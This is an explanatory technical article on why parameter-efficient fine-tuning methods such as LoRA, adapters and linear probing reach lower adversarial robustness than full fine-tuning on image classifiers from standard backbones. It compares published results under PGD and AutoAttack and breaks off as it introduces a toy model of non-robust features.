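# Why frozen non-robust features limit the adversarial robustness of lightweight fine-tuning

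## Adversarial fine-tuning and lightweight adaptation

Adversarial fine-tuning makes a trained neural network more resistant to inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Lightweight adaptation, also called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, fits a large network to a new task by training a small set of parameters and freezing the rest. Researchers combine the two because adversarial training is slow and needs a lot of memory, and because storing a full copy of a large network for every task takes a lot of space. The resulting network is usually less resistant to attack than the same network after adversarial training of all its weights, even when the two are equally accurate on ordinary inputs.

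Most of this research concerns image classifiers built on a backbone, a pretrained network whose features are reused for a new task. Standard backbones are pretrained only on clean images, while robust backbones are pretrained on adversarially perturbed images. Standard backbones get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on clean images but stop predicting it under a small, well-chosen perturbation.

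### Attacks, and how to measure resistance to them

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies very close to one the classifier gets right. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this formally. Given an image x of class c, a distance measure d and a number ε, an adversarial example is any valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε that the classifier assigns to a class other than c. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and d and ε together make up the threat model.

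The most common distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may choose each change separately. The usual test also assumes that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. Ordinary networks have no defence against this. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier to 98.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but its accuracy fell to 0.00% under attack at 8/255.

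Finding the worst image within the budget is an optimisation problem. Training lowers the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, by changing the weights. The attacker raises the same loss by changing the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard way to do this. From a random point within the budget, the attack repeats the step

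x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign ∇ₓL(x′, y) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has exceeded its budget back to the limit. The update uses only the sign of the gradient because each pixel has its own budget, so moving one pixel less doesn't let another move more. PGD-7 repeats this update seven times. With α = 2/255, seven steps can move a pixel by up to 14/255, more than enough to reach the limit of an 8/255 budget from its original value. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

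Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed on images where the one used failed. The weaker the attack, the looser the bound. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% for their adversarially trained network under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein later reduced the accuracy of a network from the same work to 44.0%.

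PGD can also fail completely. If the network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on one published defence by dividing all its class scores by a constant. This didn't change any of its decisions, but PGD then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

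Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of 49 published models by more than 10 points. One defence had 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0.00% under the full ensemble. AutoAttack has since become the usual way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

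Many published comparisons of fine-tuning methods rest mainly on PGD. Yuan and colleagues report a fully fine-tuned network that scores 52.85% under PGD-20 and 48.26% under AutoAttack. That difference is larger than the one they report between full fine-tuning and a common lightweight method, so the methods' scores are comparable only when they come from the same attack.

### One step of adversarial fine-tuning

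Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, write the version for fine-tuning with two groups of parameters, the frozen ones θ and the tunable ones θ̂:

min over θ̂ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ, θ̂) ]

E is the average over labelled images (x, y), and δ is the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In full fine-tuning, θ is empty and θ̂ is the whole network.

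Each training step draws a batch of images and runs PGD-7 on each against the current model. Each of the seven repetitions needs a forward pass through the entire network to compute the loss and a backward pass through the entire network to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. The program then holds the attacked images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss on them with respect to θ̂ alone, and adjusts θ̂ slightly to reduce the loss. The next step attacks a new batch using the updated model. The update treats δ as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on θ̂. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still steadily lowers the adversarial loss.

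Freezing a layer shields it from the trainer and not from the attacker. Suppose that a frozen part g turns the image into a representation z = g(x), and that a small trainable classifier reads z. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack follows is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L

where J(x) is the Jacobian of g, the table of how strongly each component of z responds to each pixel. Training the classifier changes the right-hand factor. Nothing in θ̂ can change J. If a tiny change in the pixels produces a large change in z, the attacker can use it at every step of training and again at test time. When the trainable parameters sit inside the network and not on top of it, they can alter what happens between the frozen matrices, but those matrices remain in the chain.

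The full backward pass also limits how much time lightweight training can save. Yuan and colleagues measured about 8 hours for lightweight training, compared with 11 for full adversarial fine-tuning. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found that a lightweight method took 1.63 seconds per step, compared with 1.12 for full fine-tuning, though it used somewhat less memory.

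### The parts of a vision transformer

Nearly all the relevant experiments use the vision transformer, or ViT. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The base size, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

The model's first step, the patch embedding, cuts the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each by a learned matrix to give a token, a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds an extra token, the class token, whose final value represents the whole image. It also adds a learned vector to every token to mark its position.

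Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, three matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. Each token then receives a weighted sum of all the tokens' values. The weights depend on how well its query matches each token's key, and a softmax makes them sum to one. A fourth matrix transforms the result into the block's output. The second block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and reduces them back to 768. Before each block, layer normalisation rescales every token to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and a learned bias. After each block, a residual connection adds the block's input to its output. At the end, the head turns the class token into one score per class. In fine-tuning, the head is a single linear map. The attention and MLP matrices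 hold about 85 of the 86 million parameters.

### What each lightweight method trains

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for language models. The method freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank r = 16, B is 768 by 16 and A is 16 by 768, which gives 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 589,824, or about 4%. The change BA can act in at most 16 independent directions. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained network, and a constant factor α/r scales the product. After training, the scaled product can be added into W, so the network keeps its original shape and speed.

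Adapters are small new modules. Hua and colleagues place one after the MLP block in each layer. Each one reduces every token from 768 numbers to 96, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 768 and adds it to the token.

Deep visual prompts change the input to each layer but not the layer's weights. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adds a few learned tokens to the sequence at every layer, then discards their outputs and adds new ones at the next. The prompts affect the other tokens only through attention, which mixes the prompts' values into them. On clean images, this method beats full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 tasks, so if it does worse under attack, the reason is not simply that it is too weak to learn the task.

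Bias tuning trains only the head and the constants b in expressions of the form Wx + b. Linear probing trains only the head. The table gives parameter counts calculated from the settings Hua and colleagues used on ViT-Base. Every method trains a new head, but only the last row includes it in the count.

| Method | What changes | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | about 86 million |
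| Adapters | t becomes t + U·φ(Dt) after each MLP, with D and U trainable and φ nonlinear | about 1.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 16 | W becomes W + BA in the query and value matrices | about 590,000 |
| Bias tuning | b becomes b′ throughout | about 100,000 |
| Deep prompts, 10 per layer | [tokens] becomes [tokens, prompts] at each layer | about 92,000 |
| Linear probing, 10 classes | the head only | 7,690 |

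LoRA setups can differ widely in how many parameters they train. Yuan and colleagues apply rank-32 LoRA to the query, key and value matrices and both MLP matrices, which gives 4.72 million trainable parameters, eight times the figure in the table. Their own variant also applies LoRA to the patch embedding and the head, and adds a trainable layer normalisation before each BA.

Wang and colleagues train some of the model's existing weights instead of adding modules. They run one epoch of adversarial training to see which weights receive the largest gradients, then train about 5% of the weights and freeze the others. The change to a weight matrix is then sparse, but its rank has no fixed limit.

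### Ceiling and shortfall

The robustness gap is the robust accuracy of full adversarial fine-tuning minus that of a lightweight method, with the same backbone, data and attack. It ranges from a few percentage points to almost all of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy, depending on the method and the backbone.

To say that frozen weights "cap" robustness can mean two different things. The frozen weights may rule out a robust solution, so that no setting of θ̂ would do better. Or a better setting may exist and training may not find it. Call the best robust accuracy that any setting of the trainable parameters could reach the ceiling C, and the amount by which the trained network misses it the shortfall S. Each method then scores C − S, and

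gap = (C_full − C_light) + (S_light − S_full)

Mądry and colleagues made a similar distinction for ordinary adversarial training, between how well the min-max problem is solved and how good its best value is. The best value depends on the architecture and, when parameters are frozen, also on θ. Their experiments also show how hard it is to tell from results alone whether the optimization failed or the best value was poor. Some of their small networks, trained against PGD, gave every image the same label. They attributed this to a lack of capacity, which is plausible, but a collapsed run does not by itself show that no better parameter setting existed.

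Full fine-tuning can produce any change to the weights that LoRA, bias tuning or training a subset of the weights can, so for these methods the ceiling C_light cannot exceed C_full. This guarantee does not extend to adapters and prompts, because they add parts that the original model lacks. For LoRA, the gap between the two ceilings must also shrink as the rank grows, because applying LoRA to every matrix at full rank, with trainable biases, roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning (Hu et al.).

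Adversarial fine-tuning can train under 4% of a model's weights and still reach the usual level of robustness. On ViT-Base and CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reach 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack by training 3.1 million selected weights, compared with 41.2% for full fine-tuning and 38.6% for LoRA with 4.7 million parameters. Full fine-tuning could have produced the sparse solution, so it must have fallen short of what it could achieve, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The margin is small enough that another random seed might reverse it, and on a different architecture, Swin-B, the sparse method trails by 2.7 points.

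Each explanation of the gap in the following sections claims either a ceiling, which limits the robustness that any setting of θ̂ can reach with the network frozen, or a shortfall, which means that ordinary training missed a better setting. Establishing a ceiling takes a proof or something close to one, because the claim covers settings that no one has tried, and a single run that exceeds the claimed limit refutes it. To show a shortfall, it is enough to find one setting, within the same frozen network, that beats what ordinary training found.

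## How large the robustness gap is

With a standard backbone, LoRA's robust accuracy is usually about 3 to 8 percentage points below that of full adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, adapters, prompts and bias tuning are 17 to 21 points below, and a linear probe is about 50 points below, which leaves it with almost no robustness. With a robust backbone, most of the gap disappears, and in many comparisons the lightweight methods are more robust than full adversarial fine-tuning. These figures come from a few papers with different training recipes, and they vary much more on harder datasets.

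### Six methods from a standard backbone

Hua and colleagues compared the widest range of methods. They adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B and Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a set of object photographs in about 250 categories. Each run started from one of three backbones. The standard backbone was trained to classify ImageNet-1k, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The robust backbone was trained on the same task under attack at 4/255. The third, available only for ViT, was CLIP, which was trained, also without attacks, to match a far larger set of web images with their captions. All fine-tuning used PGD-7 and all testing used PGD-10, both at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent, for ViT-B.

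| Method | CIFAR-10, standard backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech256, standard backbone | Caltech256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.91 / 50.45 | 89.32 / 51.62 | 52.82 / 25.91 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
| LoRA | 82.42 / 47.68 | 90.03 / 56.28 | 1.01 / 1.07 | 75.22 / 45.16 |
| Deep prompts | 68.61 / 31.40 | 88.64 / 54.25 | 36.94 / 9.89 | 75.54 / 46.79 |
| Bias tuning | 56.30 / 31.19 | 88.29 / 52.94 | 41.07 / 16.07 | 77.09 / 47.19 |
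| Adapters | 64.19 / 29.13 | 88.17 / 52.63 | 46.24 / 10.94 | 78.11 / 46.51 |
| Linear probing | 52.99 / 0.21 | 84.42 / 35.81 | 53.80 / 0.50 | 79.35 / 48.22 |

On CIFAR-10 from the standard backbone, LoRA comes within 2.8 points of full fine-tuning, and no other lightweight method comes within 19. Parameter counts do not explain this order, since the adapters have about three times as many trainable parameters as LoRA here but end 18.6 points below it. Results on Swin-B are similar. LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 4.1 points, while prompts and bias tuning trail it by 17, adapters by 19 and linear probing by 50.

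The weaker methods also lose clean accuracy. Adapters reach 64.19% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, against 87.91% for full fine-tuning. They have enough capacity for the ordinary task, since adapters, bias tuning and full fine-tuning all reach about 98% when trained on clean images starting from the robust backbone. But adapters fail to learn the adversarial version of the task from a standard backbone, which lowers both their clean and robust accuracy. Linear probing, by contrast, still classifies about half of the clean images correctly, but the attack causes it to misclassify nearly all of those.

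Caltech256 is harder for every method. Full fine-tuning reaches 25.91%, and the best lightweight method, bias tuning, reaches 16.07%. On Swin-B, full fine-tuning reaches 34.77%, and the best lightweight method, prompt tuning, reaches 18.36%. LoRA's scores of about 1% on ViT-B come from a run that collapsed, so they aren't useful for estimating its robustness gap on this dataset.

More pretraining data does not make up for the lack of adversarial pretraining. With CLIP as the backbone, full fine-tuning reaches 45.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and LoRA reaches 41.01%, both lower than with the ImageNet-1k backbone. A linear probe on CLIP has much better clean accuracy than one on the ImageNet backbone, 74.88% against 52.99%, but its robust accuracy is 0.00%. On Caltech256 with CLIP, adapters reach 6.60% robust accuracy and full fine-tuning reaches 5.29%. This is the only case in these experiments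 where a lightweight method beats full fine-tuning on a standard backbone, but the adapters had barely learned the task, with a clean accuracy of 7.95%.

PGD-10 is a fairly weak test, and Hua and colleagues report scores under the stronger AutoAttack only for the robust Swin-B backbone. On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack lowers that backbone's accuracy from 59.12% to 54.9% with full fine-tuning and from 56.88% to 53.0% with LoRA, so full fine-tuning stays ahead. Accuracy with linear probing falls much further, from 37.30% to 26.6%. PGD-10 may therefore overstate the robustness of some methods more than others, and the gaps measured on the standard backbone could be a few points off in either direction.

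### The robust backbone as a control

With a robust backbone, four of the five lightweight methods beat full fine-tuning on ViT-B and CIFAR-10, so a small number of trainable parameters is not enough to cause the gap. LoRA reaches 56.28% robust accuracy, against 51.62% for full fine-tuning, and prompts, bias tuning and adapters also score higher than full fine-tuning. Linear probing rises from 0.21% with the standard backbone to 35.81% with the robust one, although it trains the same 7,690 parameters in both cases. On Caltech256, linear probing with the robust backbone is the best of the six methods, 11.5 points above full fine-tuning.

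The reversal does not hold for Swin-B on CIFAR-10, where full fine-tuning leads linear probing by a wide margin and every other lightweight method by 1.7 to 3.4 points.

Full fine-tuning can also damage the robust features it starts with, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. To measure this damage, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the robust backbones on clean images only and then attacked the resulting models. On Caltech256 with Swin-B, robust accuracy was 47.10% after linear probing and 0.16% after full fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning restores much of the lost robustness, but not necessarily all of it.

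Their remedy is to train the head first, by adversarial linear probing, before fine-tuning the other parameters. With a random head, full fine-tuning of the robust Swin-B averages 48.3% under AutoAttack over five datasets, below LoRA at 50.6% and bias tuning at 52.5%. With the pretrained head, full fine-tuning averages 57.0%, about 3 points above the best lightweight method, LoRA, at 53.7%. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the other three. Having few trainable parameters might explain a 3-point gap, but it cannot explain the gaps of 17 to 21 points that adapters, prompts and bias tuning show on CIFAR-10 from a standard backbone, because the same methods, with the same number of trainable parameters, come much closer to full fine-tuning from a robust one. Linear probing is a partial exception. With Swin-B on CIFAR-10, it trails full fine-tuning by 50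 points from the standard backbone and still by 22 from the robust one.

Linear probing depends more than the other methods on how well the backbone already suits the new task. Hua and colleagues paired models across five datasets and found a correlation of 0.896 between how linear probing fared against full fine-tuning in clean training and how it fared in adversarial training. Robust ImageNet features separate the objects in Caltech256 well but are less suited to the small, blurred images of CIFAR-10, and training a linear head cannot change those features.

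Full fine-tuning freezes nothing, but it also does worse from a standard backbone than from a robust one. It loses 1.2 points with ViT-B and 7.3 with Swin-B on CIFAR-10, and 10.8 and 14.4 on Caltech256. Under full fine-tuning, both backbones allow the same final weights, so the best possible result is the same and the whole difference is in how close training gets to it. Bias tuning with ViT-B on Caltech256 loses 31.1 points from the same change of backbone. Freezing can't explain all of that loss, because full fine-tuning loses 10.8 points in the same setting.

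### Equal clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy

Yuan and colleagues set out to make standard backbones robust cheaply, without any adversarial pretraining. Their method, FullLoRA, is the LoRA variant that also covers the patch embedding and the head, with a normalisation step before each low-rank product:

h = Wx + BA · ( a · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + b )

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's components, and a and b are a learned scale and bias. The method adds normalisation because the scales and biases of the existing normalisation layers differ sharply between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. One drawback is that BA can't be folded into W after training, unlike in ordinary LoRA, because μ and σ depend on the input.

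They compared it with ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning, using ViT-B and rank 32, on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images), TinyImageNet (200 classes), Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and ImageNet. The first three columns of scores give clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA | Gap for LoRA | Gap for FullLoRA |
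|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.16 / 46.97 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.02 / 27.49 | 63.91 / 22.53 | 61.23 / 25.80 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 44.79 / 22.07 | 45.12 / 18.42 | 45.25 / 20.80 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Imagenette | 93.40 / 67.60 | 94.00 / 60.00 | 93.48 / 64.02 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet | 73.82 / 47.39 | 73.84 / 42.32 | 73.98 / 45.17 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

In every row, LoRA matches or beats full fine-tuning on clean images but trails it under attack. The largest gap, 7.6 points on Imagenette, is the least certain because it amounts to 38 images in a test set of only 500. On two other architectures, LoRA also falls slightly behind on clean CIFAR-10 images, by 1.6 points on ViT-S and 0.4 on Swin-B, and its gaps under attack are 4.9 and 3.5 points.

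The robustness gap is easiest to interpret when clean accuracy is nearly equal, because adversarial training generally gives up some clean accuracy for robustness. In the CIFAR-100 row, LoRA is 2.9 points ahead on clean images and 5.0 behind on attacked ones, but a network that had simply adapted less to the attacks might show the same pattern. Several comparisons at nearly equal clean accuracy avoid this problem. On ImageNet, the clean scores differ by 0.02 points and the robust scores by 5.1. When Yuan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with MART, a loss that puts more weight on misclassified images, LoRA had 61.70% clean accuracy against 61.82%, and 23.36% robust accuracy against 28.23%.

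Wang and colleagues provide another such pair, trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a loss that penalises the network for changing its prediction when an attacker perturbs the image. Their LoRA model has 86.26% clean accuracy and 38.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 86.24% and 41.38% for their fully fine-tuned model.

These matched pairs are the most direct evidence that robustness needs broader changes to the weights than clean accuracy does. The ImageNet pair is especially informative because the backbone had already learned ImageNet classification, so robustness was the main thing left to learn. LoRA differs from full fine-tuning in the rank of its updates, the layers it changes and how training proceeds. Any of these differences could explain the robustness gap, and the pairs don't show which of them do.

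Yuan and colleagues state a budget of 8/255 for all their attacks, but their ImageNet scores look high for that budget. They give no separate figure for ImageNet, where 4/255 is more usual. *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists an adversarially trained ViT-B with 76.7% clean accuracy and 53.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255. A similar network scoring 47.39% under twice that budget would be surprisingly good, so the ImageNet rows may use 4/255. The comparison between methods still holds as long as all three faced the same budget, but these scores can't be reliably compared with ImageNet results from other papers.

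As in the work of Hua and colleagues, the number of trained parameters predicts robustness poorly. Yuan and colleagues also tested Aurora, which factorises its weight updates so tightly that it trains only about 90,000 parameters, and it reaches 39.87% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. UniPELT, which combines several lightweight methods, trains 11.42 million parameters and reaches 44.63%, slightly less than LoRA achieves with 4.72 million.

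FullLoRA removes roughly half to two thirds of LoRA's gap. The remaining difference of 1.3 points or more is unlikely to be noise in FullLoRA's scores, since its AutoAttack results have a standard deviation of about 0.1 points over five runs. FullLoRA's improvement over LoRA may depend on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues added the normalisation to LoRA and gained 0.4 points on ViT-B and nothing on Swin-B.

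### Two conclusions from similar evidence

Hua and colleagues conclude that lightweight methods fail, or do much worse, without a robust backbone, while Yuan and colleagues conclude that tuning about 5% of the parameters of a standard backbone gives robustness comparable to full fine-tuning. Despite these seemingly incompatible conclusions, the two groups measured nearly the same gap in the one case both tested, ordinary LoRA on ViT-B and CIFAR-10 from a standard ImageNet backbone. The gap is 2.8 points under PGD-10 in the first paper and 2.9 points under PGD-20 in the second.

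| | Hua and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of LoRA | 16 | 32 |
| Matrices adapted | query and value | query, key, value and both MLP matrices |
| Trainable parameters in LoRA | about 590,000 | 4.72 million |
| Other lightweight methods | adapters, prompts, bias tuning, linear probing | Aurora, UniPELT, FullLoRA, two kinds of single-component tuning |
| Fewest training images per class | 57 (Caltech256) | 500 (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet) |
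| Attack used for the standard backbone | PGD-10 | PGD-20, PGD-100, CW-20 and AutoAttack |

The CIFAR-10 results agree even though one LoRA has eight times as many parameters as the other. This suggests that adding rank and adapting more matrices does little to narrow the gap, at least on this dataset, but the evidence is weak because the two training recipes differ in many other ways.

Much of the disagreement comes from which methods were tested. The pessimistic conclusion rests largely on adapters, prompts, bias tuning and linear probing, none of which Yuan and colleagues tested in that form. Hua and colleagues' own figures for LoRA on CIFAR-10 would support the optimistic conclusion nearly as well.

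The rest comes from Caltech256, which has 57 training images per class. Scarce data may hurt lightweight methods more than full fine-tuning when the backbone is standard, but Caltech256 also has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, and neither paper varied the number of images while holding everything else fixed. The papers also have no usable figure for LoRA on a small dataset, because its runs on Caltech256 collapsed.

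The training setup can affect the gap as much as the data does. On TinyImageNet, Yuan and colleagues found a gap of 3.7 points for rank-32 LoRA. Wang and colleagues used the same rank, number of trainable parameters and kind of backbone, but found a gap of 10.0 points (4.89% for LoRA and 14.92% for full fine-tuning). They attribute LoRA's poor result to its low rank, but rank cannot be the only reason, since LoRA of the same rank did much better in the earlier paper. The two papers used different input resolutions and learning rates.

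### Newer comparisons

The absolute scores in both earlier papers are now dated. Wu and colleagues list a baseline convolutional network that scores 67.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 20 points above the best figure from Yuan and colleagues. That network was trained with the help of images from a generative model. The differences between methods may hold up better than the scores, but nobody has shown that a gap measured at 48% would be the same at 68%.

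In the most recent comparison from standard backbones, Wang and colleagues also find that LoRA trails, by amounts similar to those in the earlier work. Under AutoAttack, the gap on CIFAR-10 is 2.5 points for ViT-B, 5.6 for ViT-S and 6.1 for Swin-B, and the gap on CIFAR-100 is 2.8 for ViT-B. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they find that LoRA also loses clean accuracy under the standard adversarial loss, by 5.5 points for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, so LoRA does not always preserve clean accuracy. DoRA, which trains the length and direction of the weights separately, cuts the AutoAttack gap for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 to 0.9 points.

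Their sparse method, which trains selected weights of the original network, does better still in most cases. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.8 points behind full fine-tuning under AutoAttack, and on TinyImageNet, where LoRA nearly fails, it is 0.6 points behind. Freezing about 95% of a standard backbone therefore does not necessarily cause a large gap on a hard dataset.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same networks on images from other sources, where LoRA's gap often disappears. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, LoRA scores 27.10% under PGD-20 and full fine-tuning scores 25.05%, although full fine-tuning leads by 2.0 points on the original test set. LoRA is also slightly ahead on ImageNet photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes and on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It is behind on corrupted TinyImageNet images, where both methods score under 3%.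 These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report no AutoAttack scores for these tests, but the results raise the possibility that some of full fine-tuning's advantage is specific to the data it trained on.

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) covered far more backbones but only the two extremes of fine-tuning, training either all the weights or only a linear head. They trained 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six datasets of roughly 1,000 to 7,000 training images. They used perturbations of up to 4/255 during training and tuned the learning rates separately for every combination. They then tested each network on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur and noise, and against AutoAttack under three ways of measuring the size of a perturbation.

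Adding up the accuracies over five tests and six datasets gives a score out of 30. The best fully fine-tuned network scores 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. That is 53% higher in relative terms than the best linear probe, which averages about 43%. The total includes accuracy on clean and corrupted images, so this difference is not strictly a robustness gap. The study also didn't test LoRA or adapters, which lie between linear probing and full fine-tuning.

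In its comparison of pretrained backbones, the three top-ranked linear probes all use robust backbones, as the results of Hua and colleagues would suggest. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, however, a standard convolutional network ranks first and the best robust backbone ranks ninth. When full fine-tuning lasts only 5 epochs, robust backbones again take the top three places. They seem to help most when few weights can be adjusted or training is short. The comparison may understate the benefit of robust pretraining, since only five of the 40 backbones are robust and all five were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, while the standard backbone that ranks first after 50 epochs was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-22k.

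### Results that measure something else

Some recent papers rank lightweight methods above full fine-tuning, or report very high robust accuracy for them, because they address a different question. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a standard ViT-Base on clean images only, using seven methods, and repeatedly tested its robustness during training with PGD attacks at 1/255. On Caltech256, robust accuracy for several methods reached about 25% after about 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%.

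Each method's score is an area that summarises its best available combinations of clean and robust accuracy, and larger is better. On CIFAR-10, bias tuning scored 0.21, LoRA 0.14, full fine-tuning 0.11 and linear probing 0.06. On Caltech256, the best method was Compacter, a compact form of adapter, at 0.34, with full fine-tuning at 0.26 and LoRA at 0.23. These scores measure how much resistance to very small perturbations remains without training for robustness. They are a poor guide to how well each method gains robustness from adversarial training, which produces a quite different ranking on CIFAR-10.

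Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why changing more weights should make a network more fragile, but the derivation contains a mistake. They imagine an input with d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise of variance 1, where y is the class, +1 or −1, and η is the strength of the feature. The frozen classifier averages the features, and fine-tuning doubles the weight on k of them. For 99% accuracy they derive the condition

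η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

and infer that full fine-tuning, with k = d, can rely on weaker and more easily disturbed features. This treats the k doubled features as k new, independent ones. When k = d, fine-tuning merely doubles every weight, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, so the condition should remain η ≥ 2.33/√d. The measurements stand on their own, but the model does not explain them.

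Wu and colleagues report robust accuracies above 90% for an adapter on a frozen standard backbone. The adapter sits inside a convolutional network and learns to separate the robust and non-robust parts of its features. On CIFAR-10, the network reaches 93.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, they use what they call a gray-box attack, in which the attacker knows the public backbone but not the adapter and computes every perturbation on the backbone alone. Under PGD, the same network classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones (97.9% against 94.3%), which suggests that the perturbations do not target the network being tested.

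Such transferred attacks can also make full fine-tuning look better for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), attacks computed on three public backbones remained effective after LoRA fine-tuning on ImageNet but lost much of their effect after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning moves the network further from the one used to compute the attacks, but this would not hinder an attacker with access to the final weights. *Elytra* (2025) calls for similar caution. Its LoRA patches for a ViT-B/16 reach about 98% accuracy on AutoAttack images, almost the same as on clean ones, which suggests that the adversarial images were fixed in advance. In the same experiments, conventional adversarial training gives higher accuracy on attacked images when fewer parameters are frozen.

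Wu and colleagues tested their adapter on a frozen backbone against an attacker who knows the whole network. With a standard backbone, accuracy is 93.8% on clean images but 2.5% under AutoAttack. With an adversarially trained backbone, the same kind of adapter scores 51.6% under attack, compared with 48.4% for the backbone alone. The standard result may not show the best an adapter could do, because their default training perturbs intermediate features and never the pixels. Still, the adapter adds little to the frozen network's robustness: 2.5 points on the standard backbone, 3.2 on the adversarially trained one, and 4.3 on a stronger one that starts at 67.9%.

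## What non-robust features are

Lightweight methods are nearly as robust as full fine-tuning when the backbone is robust, but often far less robust when it is standard, so the explanation must involve the features that the frozen weights compute. The best-known account is that standard backbones rely on non-robust features. Other accounts attribute the problem to how a network stores its features, and they lead to different expectations about how much a small trainable module could repair.

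### Definitions and a toy model

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, and they treat the case of two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means that its sign tends to agree with the label. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

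E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even for γ = 0, meaning the attacker can make it favor the wrong class on average. Ordinary training does not discourage such features, because the loss on clean images depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

A model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, makes the definitions concrete. A version with convenient numbers has 101 coordinates:

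- x₁ equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise.
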